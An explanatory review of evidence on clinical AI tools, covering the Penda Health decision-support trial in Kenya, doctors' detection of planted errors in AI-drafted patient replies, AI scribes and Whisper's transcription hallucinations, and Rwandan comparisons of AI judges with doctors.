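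Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing an officer without the tool. The tool's silent version had generated several red alerts calling for a closer examination. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after seeing an officer who did have the tool, and it had recommended giving oxygen. This happened early in the study, when red alerts didn't always display properly, so nobody knows whether the officer saw them. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice created a new danger, but in three cases it failed to suggest a safer alternative, including one where the officer prescribed a drug that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

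### The randomized trial

A larger test of patients' health followed almost immediately. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. Two physicians, who didn't know which group a patient was in, then decided whether each reported problem was a treatment failure. A treatment failure could be symptoms that brought the patient back, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

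Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). That interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial didn't establish a benefit.

The raw and adjusted figures can show opposite effects because the trial randomized officers rather than patients, and the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. The Zimmerman clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while Pipeline contributed 90 and 585. The table shows what could happen if Zimmerman's patients were sicker, using similar patient numbers and invented failure rates.

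| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 1 of 100 (1.0%) | 9 of 600 (1.5%) |
| Both clinics | 31 of 1,100 (2.8%) | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) |

*A hypothetical example of how combining clinics can reverse a result.*

In this example the AI group does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attend the clinic where treatment fails more often. Something like this probably happened in the trial, but Agweyu and colleagues don't give the number of failures at each clinic, so outsiders can't confirm it. They report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average for all of them.

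Michigan Public reported the adjusted figure, a "23% decrease in treatment failures". Readers could easily take it to mean that fewer patients in the AI group had a failure, when slightly more did.

Agweyu and colleagues conclude that any benefit is probably modest, with an effect between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients. They had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. His colleague Alastair Denniston points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes.

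Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so some of the improvement may come from GPT-4o's wording rather than a change in the care patients received.

Most direct measures of care showed no clear change. Officers with the tool were no better at prescribing antibiotics for fever or at avoiding unnecessary malaria drugs, and they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure about as often as their colleagues. Some of these comparisons involved a few hundred patients or fewer, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, though the researchers hadn't planned that analysis in advance.

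### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The six physicians also examined 1,000 of the outputs behind red alerts. They rated 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate and 42.4% mostly so, for a total of 91.8%. Another 4.0% were neutral, 3.1% somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 1.1% clearly unsafe and inappropriate. The physicians then judged how far the officer had followed each piece of advice and whether that decision was justified.

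| Physicians' rating of the output | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
| All outputs | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |
| Officer's decision judged justified | 180 | 86 | 18 | 284 |

*What officers did with red alerts in the trial, from Agweyu and colleagues.*

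Officers rejected 17 of the 42 unsafe outputs (40%), compared with 22% of the safe ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they fully followed unsafe advice about as often as safe advice (21% and 20%). Of the 11 outputs the physicians considered clearly unsafe, officers followed three fully and two partly.

These counts don't show how often officers caught unsafe advice, because an officer who partly followed an unsafe output may still have followed the dangerous part. Officers avoided 33 of the 42 unsafe outputs (79%) if they left out the dangerous part in all 16 of these cases, but only 17 (40%) if they never did. Even an officer who rejected the advice may not have noticed anything wrong with it, since officers also rejected 206 safe outputs. The published figures don't show which of the 17 rejections the physicians considered justified. Nor did anyone plant known errors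 among the alerts, as other researchers have done in tests of doctors.

The sample also excludes every green and yellow response, so it would not include a case where the model gave a dangerous prescription a green tick.

Officers rejected good advice much more often than they accepted bad advice. The physicians considered only 18 of the 232 rejections justified. By that standard, officers must have rejected at least 188 safe outputs without good reason, while they fully followed nine unsafe ones. A service that checked only for automation bias would miss most of these questionable decisions.

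The physicians judged 716 of the 1,000 decisions (71.6%) unjustified, but in 487 of these the officer had followed part of the advice. For example, an alert might recommend a blood test and a different antibiotic, and the officer might change the antibiotic but skip the test. The high percentage may reflect the physicians' standard as much as the officers' decisions. The physicians approved 180 of the decisions to follow advice fully, exactly the number of safe outputs that officers followed fully. The match could be a coincidence, but it suggests that the physicians largely equated a justified decision with doing everything that safe advice recommended. An officer might have had a good reason to skip the test, such as knowing that the patient couldn't pay for it, but not recorded it in the notes.

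Agweyu and colleagues plan to release patients' notes, the AI's outputs and the outcomes, with identifying details removed, within a year of publication. Others could then check which parts of the unsafe advice officers used.

### An audit of the button version

The safety study that found "FGC" examined how officers had used the older version between July and September 2024. Agweyu and colleagues recruited 30 Kenyan doctors, who reviewed 1,469 visits. For each visit, the doctors could compare the officer's notes from before she clicked the button, the AI's response and the final record.

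The doctors judged that 99% of the responses were in line with local guidelines. They found hallucinations in 50 responses (3.4%) and potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an inappropriate medicine or the omission of an important possible diagnosis. Officers appeared to adopt 25 of these 115 fully and 42 partly, and did not act on the other 48. Follow-up records showed no resulting harm to patients.

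The officers' own notes had more problems than the AI's responses. The doctors had safety concerns about 547 of the 1,469 initial records (37%). After the AI's advice, officers fully removed the risk in 67 of these cases and partly removed it in 51. They continued with the risky plan in 420 cases, including 362 where the AI had given helpful guidance.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that officers acted on 58% of the harmful outputs but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Part of the gap can be explained by the kind of errors the AI made. In most of the cases with major safety concerns, the researchers found that the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. The officer could "follow" such advice by changing nothing, whereas good advice usually required her to change her plan. Ten of the 37 major concerns also came from a single reviewer, and many were matters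 of judgement.

When the AI endorses an officer's mistake, the mistake is still serious because the AI's check gives false reassurance. But it needs a different remedy, since a warning to be sceptical of the AI's suggestions wouldn't help an officer who had made the mistake before the AI reviewed it.

In an earlier audit of 100 cases, described by Korom and colleagues, Penda's own quality team rated 99 responses and found none harmful. If the true rate had been 7.8%, the chance of finding none would have been about one in 3,000. The model's instructions may have changed between the two audits, but the outside doctors probably also applied a stricter standard.

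Officers' own ratings were even more favourable. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers rated 31% of the button version's responses and gave 99.5% of those a thumbs-up. The two studies cover somewhat different responses, because the doctors reviewed only the longest of several formats, which accounted for 15% of use.

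### Why officers pass over good advice

When officers had to click a button to get advice, they often didn't see it. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months, partly thanks to enthusiastic colleagues. Officers told Obong'o and colleagues that they used the tool mainly for difficult cases and often skipped it when a case looked familiar. Skipping it saves time, but an officer who is confident in a wrong diagnosis has no reason to click. Obong'o and colleagues therefore recommended finding alternatives to a tool that gives advice only on request.

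Automatic alerts solved that problem but didn't make officers act. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach others and told each officer how her rate compared with everyone else's. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the rest. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and the reduction later grew to 13%.

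Coaching seems to have mattered as much as the software. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, which may help explain why its results were weaker. But the measure that Penda coached officers on counts every unresolved red alert as a failure, even when the alert is wrong. One officer complained that the tool marked her down for prescribing injections after she had recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. She could clear such an alert by giving tablets that the patient couldn't keep down. About nine in ten red alerts were mostly or definitely safe, so pressure to act on them probably did more good than harm, but Penda would need to count justified refusals separately to know.

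The share of visits in which the first response was red also fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, and hardly changed among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers learning from the advice, which is plausible, although some may only have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

Advice that doesn't fit the clinic makes officers less willing to act on the rest. According to the safety audit, officers lost confidence in the tool when it suggested tests they couldn't do or medicines they couldn't get. Njeri told Michigan Public that she finds the advice helpful about half the time, though it is seldom wrong. Correct but unhelpful advice still takes time to read, which matters when an officer has ten or twelve minutes per patient. In the 2025 study, the median visit lasted about 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it. In the trial, it lasted 11 minutes in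 both groups, so officers there may have spent less time on the alerts.

### Other clinics and newer models

Penda's clinics are a favourable place to test a tool like this. They have on-site laboratories and pharmacies, reliable digital records and staff who regularly audit one another's work. Earlier automatic reminders and other quality measures had already raised compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90% for the conditions the reminders covered. A public clinic with weaker supervision would have more errors for the AI to catch, but also fewer tests and medicines, so its officers might be unable to act on good advice. None of these studies included a rural clinic.

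The trial may also have understated the tool's effect at Penda, because officers with and without it worked in the same buildings and could share what they had learned, and because 14 days is too short to see the benefits of treating high blood pressure. There were only six deaths and 27 hospital admissions among all the patients, too few to rule out rare harms. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical help for the tool but had no role in designing or analysing the trial.

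GPT-4o is now an old model, but Penda designed the system so that the model could be replaced. A newer one would probably produce fewer unsafe alerts and miss fewer dangerous prescriptions. It would do less to change how officers respond to safe alerts, 206 of which they saw, acknowledged and didn't follow.

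## Replies and medical notes drafted by AI and signed by doctors

In many hospitals in richer countries, software now drafts replies to patients and notes of consultations, and a doctor corrects and signs them. This reverses the order at Penda's clinics, where officers made a plan and the AI commented on it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that more than 100 health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with their inboxes.

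Models that draft replies and notes have plenty of training data about nausea or diabetes but little data about the individual patient. They write a reply from a message and part of the record, or a note from a conversation full of coughs and pauses. The draft reads as if nothing were missing. The doctor may be able to add the missing information, but only if she notices the gap.

### What the drafting system doesn't know

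Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about constant nausea. The AI drafted a reply saying that the medicine might require some adjustment to her diet. A physician replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. The model could not have determined this from more medical knowledge, so somebody had to ask her.

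Sometimes the system misidentifies who is writing. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test by Tse and colleagues on messages about patients aged 12 to 17, some written by a parent or another adult. GPT-4 correctly identified the adult in 76% of the adults' messages. A mistake could be serious, because a teenager's record may contain information that a parent shouldn't see. The drafts disclosed confidential information unprompted in fewer than 1% of cases.

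Connecting the software to the full record doesn't necessarily help. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) summarises a study by Bodanki and colleagues of generative AI built into a hospital's records system. Doctors found the tool easy to use, but it regularly invented clinical details and ignored the vast majority of patients' records. A doctor who assumes the software has used the whole file has less reason to open it herself.

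### Four planted errors

In 2024, researchers at the American hospital group Mass General Brigham concluded in *The Lancet Digital Health* that AI drafts could lighten clinicians' workload and inform patients better if a clinician reviewed each one. TechTarget wrote that human review "will ensure patient safety". The advice was sensible, but it rested on the assumption that reviewers would catch the errors.

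Biro and colleagues tested this in a 2025 experiment in *npj Digital Medicine*. As PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* explains, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, edited them as they saw fit and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- One had a typing error in the name of a medicine.
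- One gave out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated a diabetic emergency in a child as a stomach bug.

The child had diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes acids build up in the blood. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, like a stomach virus, but it can kill a child who doesn't get to hospital quickly. According to Medical Economics, the message described textbook signs of the condition, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses. Only five of the 20 doctors noticed the mistake.

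The 20 doctors each saw four errors, so together they had 80 chances to catch one. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and at least 15 missed one of them, so they caught at most 26 of the 80, or about a third. PcMED Project reports a similar result, an average miss rate of 66.6%. One doctor caught all four errors, and each of the others sent at least one faulty reply.

Between seven and nine doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four doctors per draft edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would therefore wrongly credit some doctors who had missed the error.

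Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% called the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, a better model could make review less effective, because doctors would see fewer errors and expect them even less.

The experiment was small, and a catch rate based on four errors depends heavily on which four the researchers chose. A different set might have given a rate of 20% or 60%. The test was also favourable in one respect, because these were ordinary primary care problems that the reviewers were trained to recognise. An agronomist checking the dose on a leaflet she has never seen doesn't have that advantage.

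### Wrong advice for doctors trained to question it

Doctors might do better if they were taught how language models fail. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports an experiment with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendation on each. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult the AI.

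Three physicians then scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had received which advice. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's recommendations were correct. If that group also got 90.5% of cases right when the recommendation was correct, it must have got about 62% right when the recommendation was wrong to average 76.1%. On that assumption, a wrong recommendation lowered accuracy by nearly 30 percentage points.

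Bad advice may have caused only part of that loss. Good advice could also have raised the first group's performance above what its doctors would have managed alone. The trial can't separate these effects because it had no group working without AI.

An older experiment with radiologists found a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes how Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

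| Doctors | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan | 90.5% | about 62% |

*Effect of wrong suggestions on doctors' accuracy, from *Augmentation or erosion?* and, for the last row, estimated from Qazi and colleagues.*

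Experience helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The doctors in Pakistan did better, possibly because of their course, the time they had, or because some of them never looked at the advice. They also had to make their own diagnosis. The American doctors who reviewed message drafts could finish by pressing "send", and they caught only a third of the errors. These experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the type of task made the difference, but it seems plausible that people think harder about a case when they have to write the answer themselves.

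A later trial tested cues meant to make doctors more alert when they needed to be. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a traffic light and a numerical rating for each recommendation. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

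This is encouraging, and a hospital could add such a warning without hiring anybody. It should work best when the other models can produce the right answer. But they would have no more information than the first model about whether the woman with nausea was pregnant, and if they approved a draft that didn't mention the possibility, her doctor might be less likely to ask.

### How much a doctor would rewrite

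Hospitals use AI drafts mainly to save time, but a draft that needs thorough checking and rewriting may save very little. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) estimated how much rewriting such drafts need. They trained models on most of a set of 146,000 patient messages and clinicians' replies from a rural American hospital system, then compared the models' drafts with clinicians' replies to other messages.

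An AI judge searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. When tested, it agreed with expert annotators 96% of the time. Recall, precision and F1 mean the same as in the Farmer.Chat tests, with the clinician's reply as the reference.

The best commercial model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a prompt that described what good replies contain. It had 43% recall, 20% precision and an F1 of 26%. For example, suppose a doctor wants to send seven sentences and the draft has 15, three of which match hers. The draft's F1 would be 27%, and she would have to delete 12 sentences and write four.

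Seegmiller and colleagues describe an F1 of 25% to 26% as a reduction of that size in clinicians' edits. In the example, the reduction is from 22 changes to 16, but a doctor would make 22 changes only if she deleted the draft's 15 sentences one by one and then wrote her own reply. A doctor who starts with an empty screen writes seven sentences and deletes nothing. Whether the draft saves her time depends on how quickly she can read 15 sentences and remove 12, and the study didn't measure time.

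Tim Burdick, a family doctor and one of the researchers, told Dartmouth that colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guessed that the benefit would become substantial only if doctors had to edit less than 30% of a draft. By the study's estimate, even the best model's drafts needed far more editing than that.

Clinicians don't agree much with one another either. For 40 of the messages, the researchers collected replies from three clinicians and treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another. The F1 was 24%, slightly lower than the best model's. So a low score doesn't mean that a draft is wrong, and no single reply can serve as the ground truth. Any clinician would call a wrong drug name an error, but whether to include a backup plan in case symptoms get worse is partly a matter of taste, and some clinicians thought such plans burdened patients more than they helped.

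The models differed from clinicians most clearly in how they dealt with missing information.

| Reply contains | Clinicians | Models without special training | Models trained with TADPOLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment or testing plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

*Estimated share of replies with each kind of content, from Seegmiller and colleagues. The model figures are averages for three small models.*

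An untrained model usually offered an assessment and a plan where a clinician would often ask a question. This resembles a chatbot explaining an invented term instead of asking what the user means. A doctor reviewing the draft has to notice that a question is missing, which is harder than spotting a false statement because nothing on the screen looks wrong.

Further training can correct much of this, but training models to copy past replies didn't. Models the researchers fine-tuned on 144,000 real replies asked about symptoms or medicines only 2% of the time. The researchers' own method, TADPOLE, trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies, and it brought the figures much closer to the clinicians'. Ordinary doctors may ask fewer questions than the table suggests, because many of the clinicians' replies came from paid experts working from a list of themes that included asking questions.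 Newer and larger models may also ask more questions than the ones tested.

### Do doctors catch more in real inboxes?

Doctors in a simulation know that no patient will read their replies, so they may check them less carefully than they would at work. They also don't know the patients, whereas a child's own doctor would probably remember that he has diabetes. But a doctor at work may have a full waiting room and far more than 18 messages to answer.

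*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, most of which used simulated or anonymised messages. The hospitals that tried the drafts in practice reported that clinicians seldom used them and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. They didn't consistently save time, although many clinicians felt less burdened.

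*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (2024) shows some real drafts alongside the replies that doctors sent. In one example, the doctor kept the draft's first paragraph and added details about the patient to the second. In another, a patient had written about knee and elbow pain. The 103-word draft suggested a possible X-ray or referral and explained where test results would appear, and the doctor sent a 59-word reply instead. These doctors supplied the patient-specific facts that the software lacked, as the hospitals intended.

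Doctors' low use of AI drafts protects patients to some extent, even if doctors catch errors no better than they did in the experiment. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, the errors are spread evenly, and doctors use 200 of the drafts. They would then use 10 faulty drafts, and if they missed two-thirds of the errors, about seven would reach patients. If they used every draft, about 33 would. A doctor who discards a draft because it looks wrong has also caught an error, but a count of edits would not include it.

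The objection has some force, but it doesn't show that doctors catch most errors in the drafts they use. Heavy editing is weak evidence that they do, since several doctors in the experiment edited faulty drafts without removing the error. No hospital appears to have published the share of errors its doctors catch in a live inbox. The closest evidence from real care is the Nairobi trial, where officers followed some unsafe alerts that nobody had planted. A hospital could measure its own doctors' catch rate by planting errors in drafts, as long as it held those replies until someone had checked them.

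### Notes from a machine in the room

AI scribes are programs that listen to a consultation, transcribe it and write a note for the doctor to approve. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes how Fox, Markham and colleagues tested three commercial scribes on 142 consultations, including 57 mock ones. In one test scenario, a clinician suggested a thumb spica (a rigid splint) for a sore wrist, then decided on a wrist brace instead. One scribe wrote in its note that the clinician had applied the spica.

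The software picked up words that were said in the conversation but failed to recognise that the clinician had changed her mind. Another doctor reading the note a month later would not know which splint the patient got, although anyone in the room would have known.

AI scribes are already widely used. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that Healthwatch England, which represents patients, found that scribes got both drugs and diagnoses wrong. She counts 27 scribes in use in the National Health Service, none of them regulated as a medical device. These reports show that errors get into records, but not how often.

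In *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, Xi (2026) summarises a controlled comparison by Lukac and colleagues of two scribes with doctors' usual methods in outpatient clinics. Doctors using either scribe improved somewhat on measures of burnout, but effects on time spent on notes were mixed, and both scribes produced clinically significant inaccuracies. Reducing burnout is a real benefit, and less exhausted doctors might check notes better, but doctors who feel relieved may also have stopped reading closely.

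Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that human reviewers also missed specific AI errors in the discharge summaries that patients take home from emergency departments. A wrong instruction in a summary can do harm quickly, because the patient may act on it before seeing another doctor.

A summary can also go wrong by leaving something out. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) proposes sorting the errors in AI summaries by type and then assessing the harm each could cause. Assessing harm is important because a raw error count would give a misspelled street name the same weight as the wrong splint. Most of the researchers work at Tortus AI in London.

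### Words that nobody spoke

An AI scribe has to transcribe a conversation before it can summarise it. The errors of older speech software were mostly misheard words, but Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, could also add whole sentences that nobody had said. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. Their speech tends to contain long pauses and is rare in training data.

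The researchers took nearly 40 hours of interviews from a research archive, some with people who had aphasia and some with people who didn't, and cut them into 13,140 segments of about ten seconds. Human transcripts already existed for all of them. The team then looked for inventions as follows:

1. They ran the segments through Whisper in April 2023 and again in May.
2. They picked out segments where the two results differed by several words and Whisper had produced more text than the human transcriber. Whisper's inventions tended to change from one run to the next, while real words stayed the same.
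3. They checked these segments by hand.

One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". In April, Whisper added a sentence about combining softened butter in a mixing bowl, and in May it added one about dipping sticks in egg wash instead.

The hand check confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. The true figure was probably higher, because the method missed any invention that came out the same both times. Inventions affected 1.7% of the segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% of the others. Of the transcripts with inventions, 38% contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, a made-up relative or a false health condition. In one case, a speaker described a viral illness and Whisper added that he had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics", which don't exist.

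Even a 1.4% rate can add up over a consultation. A 15-minute consultation contains about 90 ten-second segments, and if each had an independent 1.4% chance of an invention, about 70% of consultations would contain at least one. This isn't an estimate for any product, because real scribes don't necessarily split recordings this way.

The pauses seem to be part of the cause. Non-speech made up 41% of the recordings of people with aphasia and 15% of the others. When the audio contains little speech, Whisper may produce the words that usually come next in text. Phrases such as "thank you for watching" suggest that its training data included online videos. The team also tried services from five rival companies on the same 187 segments, and none produced comparable inventions.

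OpenAI improved Whisper in late 2023, and by December it still invented text in only 12 of the 187 segments. Nine of those 12 came from people with aphasia. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, used transcripts from October 2023 and a different selection of recordings. It confirmed 56 inventions, all from Whisper. Speech from people with aphasia made up 70% of the segments but accounted for 53 of the 56 inventions.

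A later version of Whisper, large-v3, still produced text for 40.3% of clips that contained no speech, according to a test by Barański and colleagues cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). Much of this text was fillers or subtitle phrases, which a doctor would easily recognise as nonsense, but a plausible invented sentence about a medicine would be much harder to spot.

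Word error rate, the usual measure of transcription quality, can hide such inventions because it counts every wrong, missing or added word equally. A repeated "he" counts as much as an invented "not". The score also depends on what is treated as a correct transcript. Mei and colleagues asked six people with aphasia, and all of them preferred a version without their false starts and repetitions, but a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need those details. Whisper scored better than Amazon's service on lightly cleaned transcripts but worse on heavily cleaned ones.

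### When the recording is gone

Koenecke and colleagues could find the invented text because they had the recordings, but many clinics would not be able to repeat that check. Burke and Schellmann (2024), in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, reported that the company Nabla had built a scribe on Whisper, fine-tuned it on medical language and sold it to 40 health systems. Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed 7 million visits. The tool erased the audio for what the company called "data safety reasons". Schellmann also worked on both Whisper studies, so her report isn't independent of them, but Nabla confirmed the deletion.

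Nabla said that it was addressing Whisper's hallucinations and that doctors had to edit and approve each note. A doctor checking a note relies on her memory of the conversation. She may well remember a patient she saw five minutes ago, but after a full morning's clinic she could easily accept a plausible sentence that the patient never said.

An outside auditor can't even do that. She can look for contradictions in the note and compare it with the patient's earlier records, but a plausible invention will pass both checks. If the clinic has kept the transcript, she can also check the note against it, but she won't catch an invention in the transcript itself because the note will match.

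| Error | Note only | Note and transcript | Note, transcript and recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note mentions the left knee in one line and the right knee in the next | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The note records a splint that the doctor suggested and then rejected | No | Yes | Yes |
| The transcription software invented a plausible symptom | No | No | Yes |
| The note omits an allergy that nobody mentioned | No | No | No |

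*Whether an auditor could detect an error, depending on what the clinic has kept. The examples assume that the patient's other records don't reveal the error.*

Running the software again can't replace the recording either, since the software needs the audio to produce a second version. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann, "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." Deaf people face the same problem with automatic captions, because they can't compare the text with the sound.

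The patient was also in the room and could correct the note if the clinic showed it to her. This check takes little effort and could catch a wrong splint or a medicine she never took. It would probably work least well for people with aphasia, who often have trouble writing as well as speaking, even though their transcripts seem to need the most checking.

Clinics have good reasons to delete recordings. A consultation can include things a patient has told nobody else, and a leak of the audio could be worse than an error in the note. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California state legislator, refused to let her child's clinic share recordings with technology companies. But some providers do keep the audio to check the AI's text against it, as Burke told PBS in *What to know about an AI transcription tool that hallucinates medical interactions*. A clinic that didn't want to keep every recording could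 ask a random sample of patients for permission to store theirs for a few weeks. Someone could compare those recordings with the signed notes to estimate how many errors doctors had signed, and the clinic could then delete the audio.

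## Rwanda: local clinicians compared with AI judges

Keeping the audio makes it possible to find errors in a note, but somebody still has to listen to it. In Rwanda, that kind of checking could cost more than the service itself. The country has about 60,000 community health workers. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) estimate that if each worker asked a chatbot one question every working day, paying clinicians to check the answers would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of the rate the researchers paid their own clinicians.

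AI judges would be much cheaper than doctors, so several of the same researchers tested five AI judges against Rwandan doctors. The best one matched the doctors on four of 11 criteria.

### Questions from 101 health workers

Both studies used the same questions. In four districts, 101 community health workers recorded them in Kinyarwanda on a phone app, describing a typical patient, what they thought was wrong and what they had done. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 recordings because they were unclear or lacked information. Linguists then corrected the machine transcripts and English translations. They changed 79% of the translations from the first program, but about 4% after the team switched to GPT-4o.

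Five language models, 14 general practitioners and six senior nurses answered the questions. Six other doctors rated the answers to 524 randomly chosen questions. In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56 out of 5 and GPT-4o 4.53, while Meditron-70B, a medical model, scored lowest of the five at 3.99. Every model scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini averaged 0.83 points more than the general practitioners. In Kinyarwanda, Meditron produced nothing usable, and the other models scored about 0.15 points lower than in English.

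The models did well, but part of their lead comes from writing longer answers. The clinicians wrote short answers and scored worst for leaving out important information. The nurses had also removed incomplete questions, where a clinician would ask for more detail and a model might guess. A follow-up study should be more realistic because it will use recordings of real consultations, according to its protocol, *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*.

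### Six doctors and five AI judges

The six doctors who rated the answers had three to five years' experience, not much more than the general practitioners they were judging. They worked in two groups, and in each group two doctors scored every answer from 1 to 5 on criteria such as medical accuracy, omissions, likelihood of harm, local context and demographic bias. The two then met with a supervisor to settle any difference of more than one point. The researchers dropped 18 questions where they couldn't settle the difference.

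In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges score the same answers. The judges' instructions contained the full criteria, four examples of the doctors' scores and a warning not to favour long answers. A judge counted as equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if its average score was almost certainly within 0.2 points of theirs.

| Judge | Criteria matched, of 11 | Overall, compared with doctors | Effect of length | Change in gap in Kinyarwanda |
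|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4 | Similar | 2.57 | +0.05 |
| MedGemma | 3 | More lenient | 1.11 | +0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | Much harsher | 1.20 | +0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | Much more lenient | 3.38 | +0.10 (uncertain) |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | More lenient | 1.98 | −0.13 |

*Performance of the AI judges, from Williams and colleagues. "Effect of length" is how many times the odds of a higher score rise with each standard deviation of extra length; for the doctors it was 1.20. The last column is in points on the five-point scale, and a plus sign means that the judge moved further from the doctors.*

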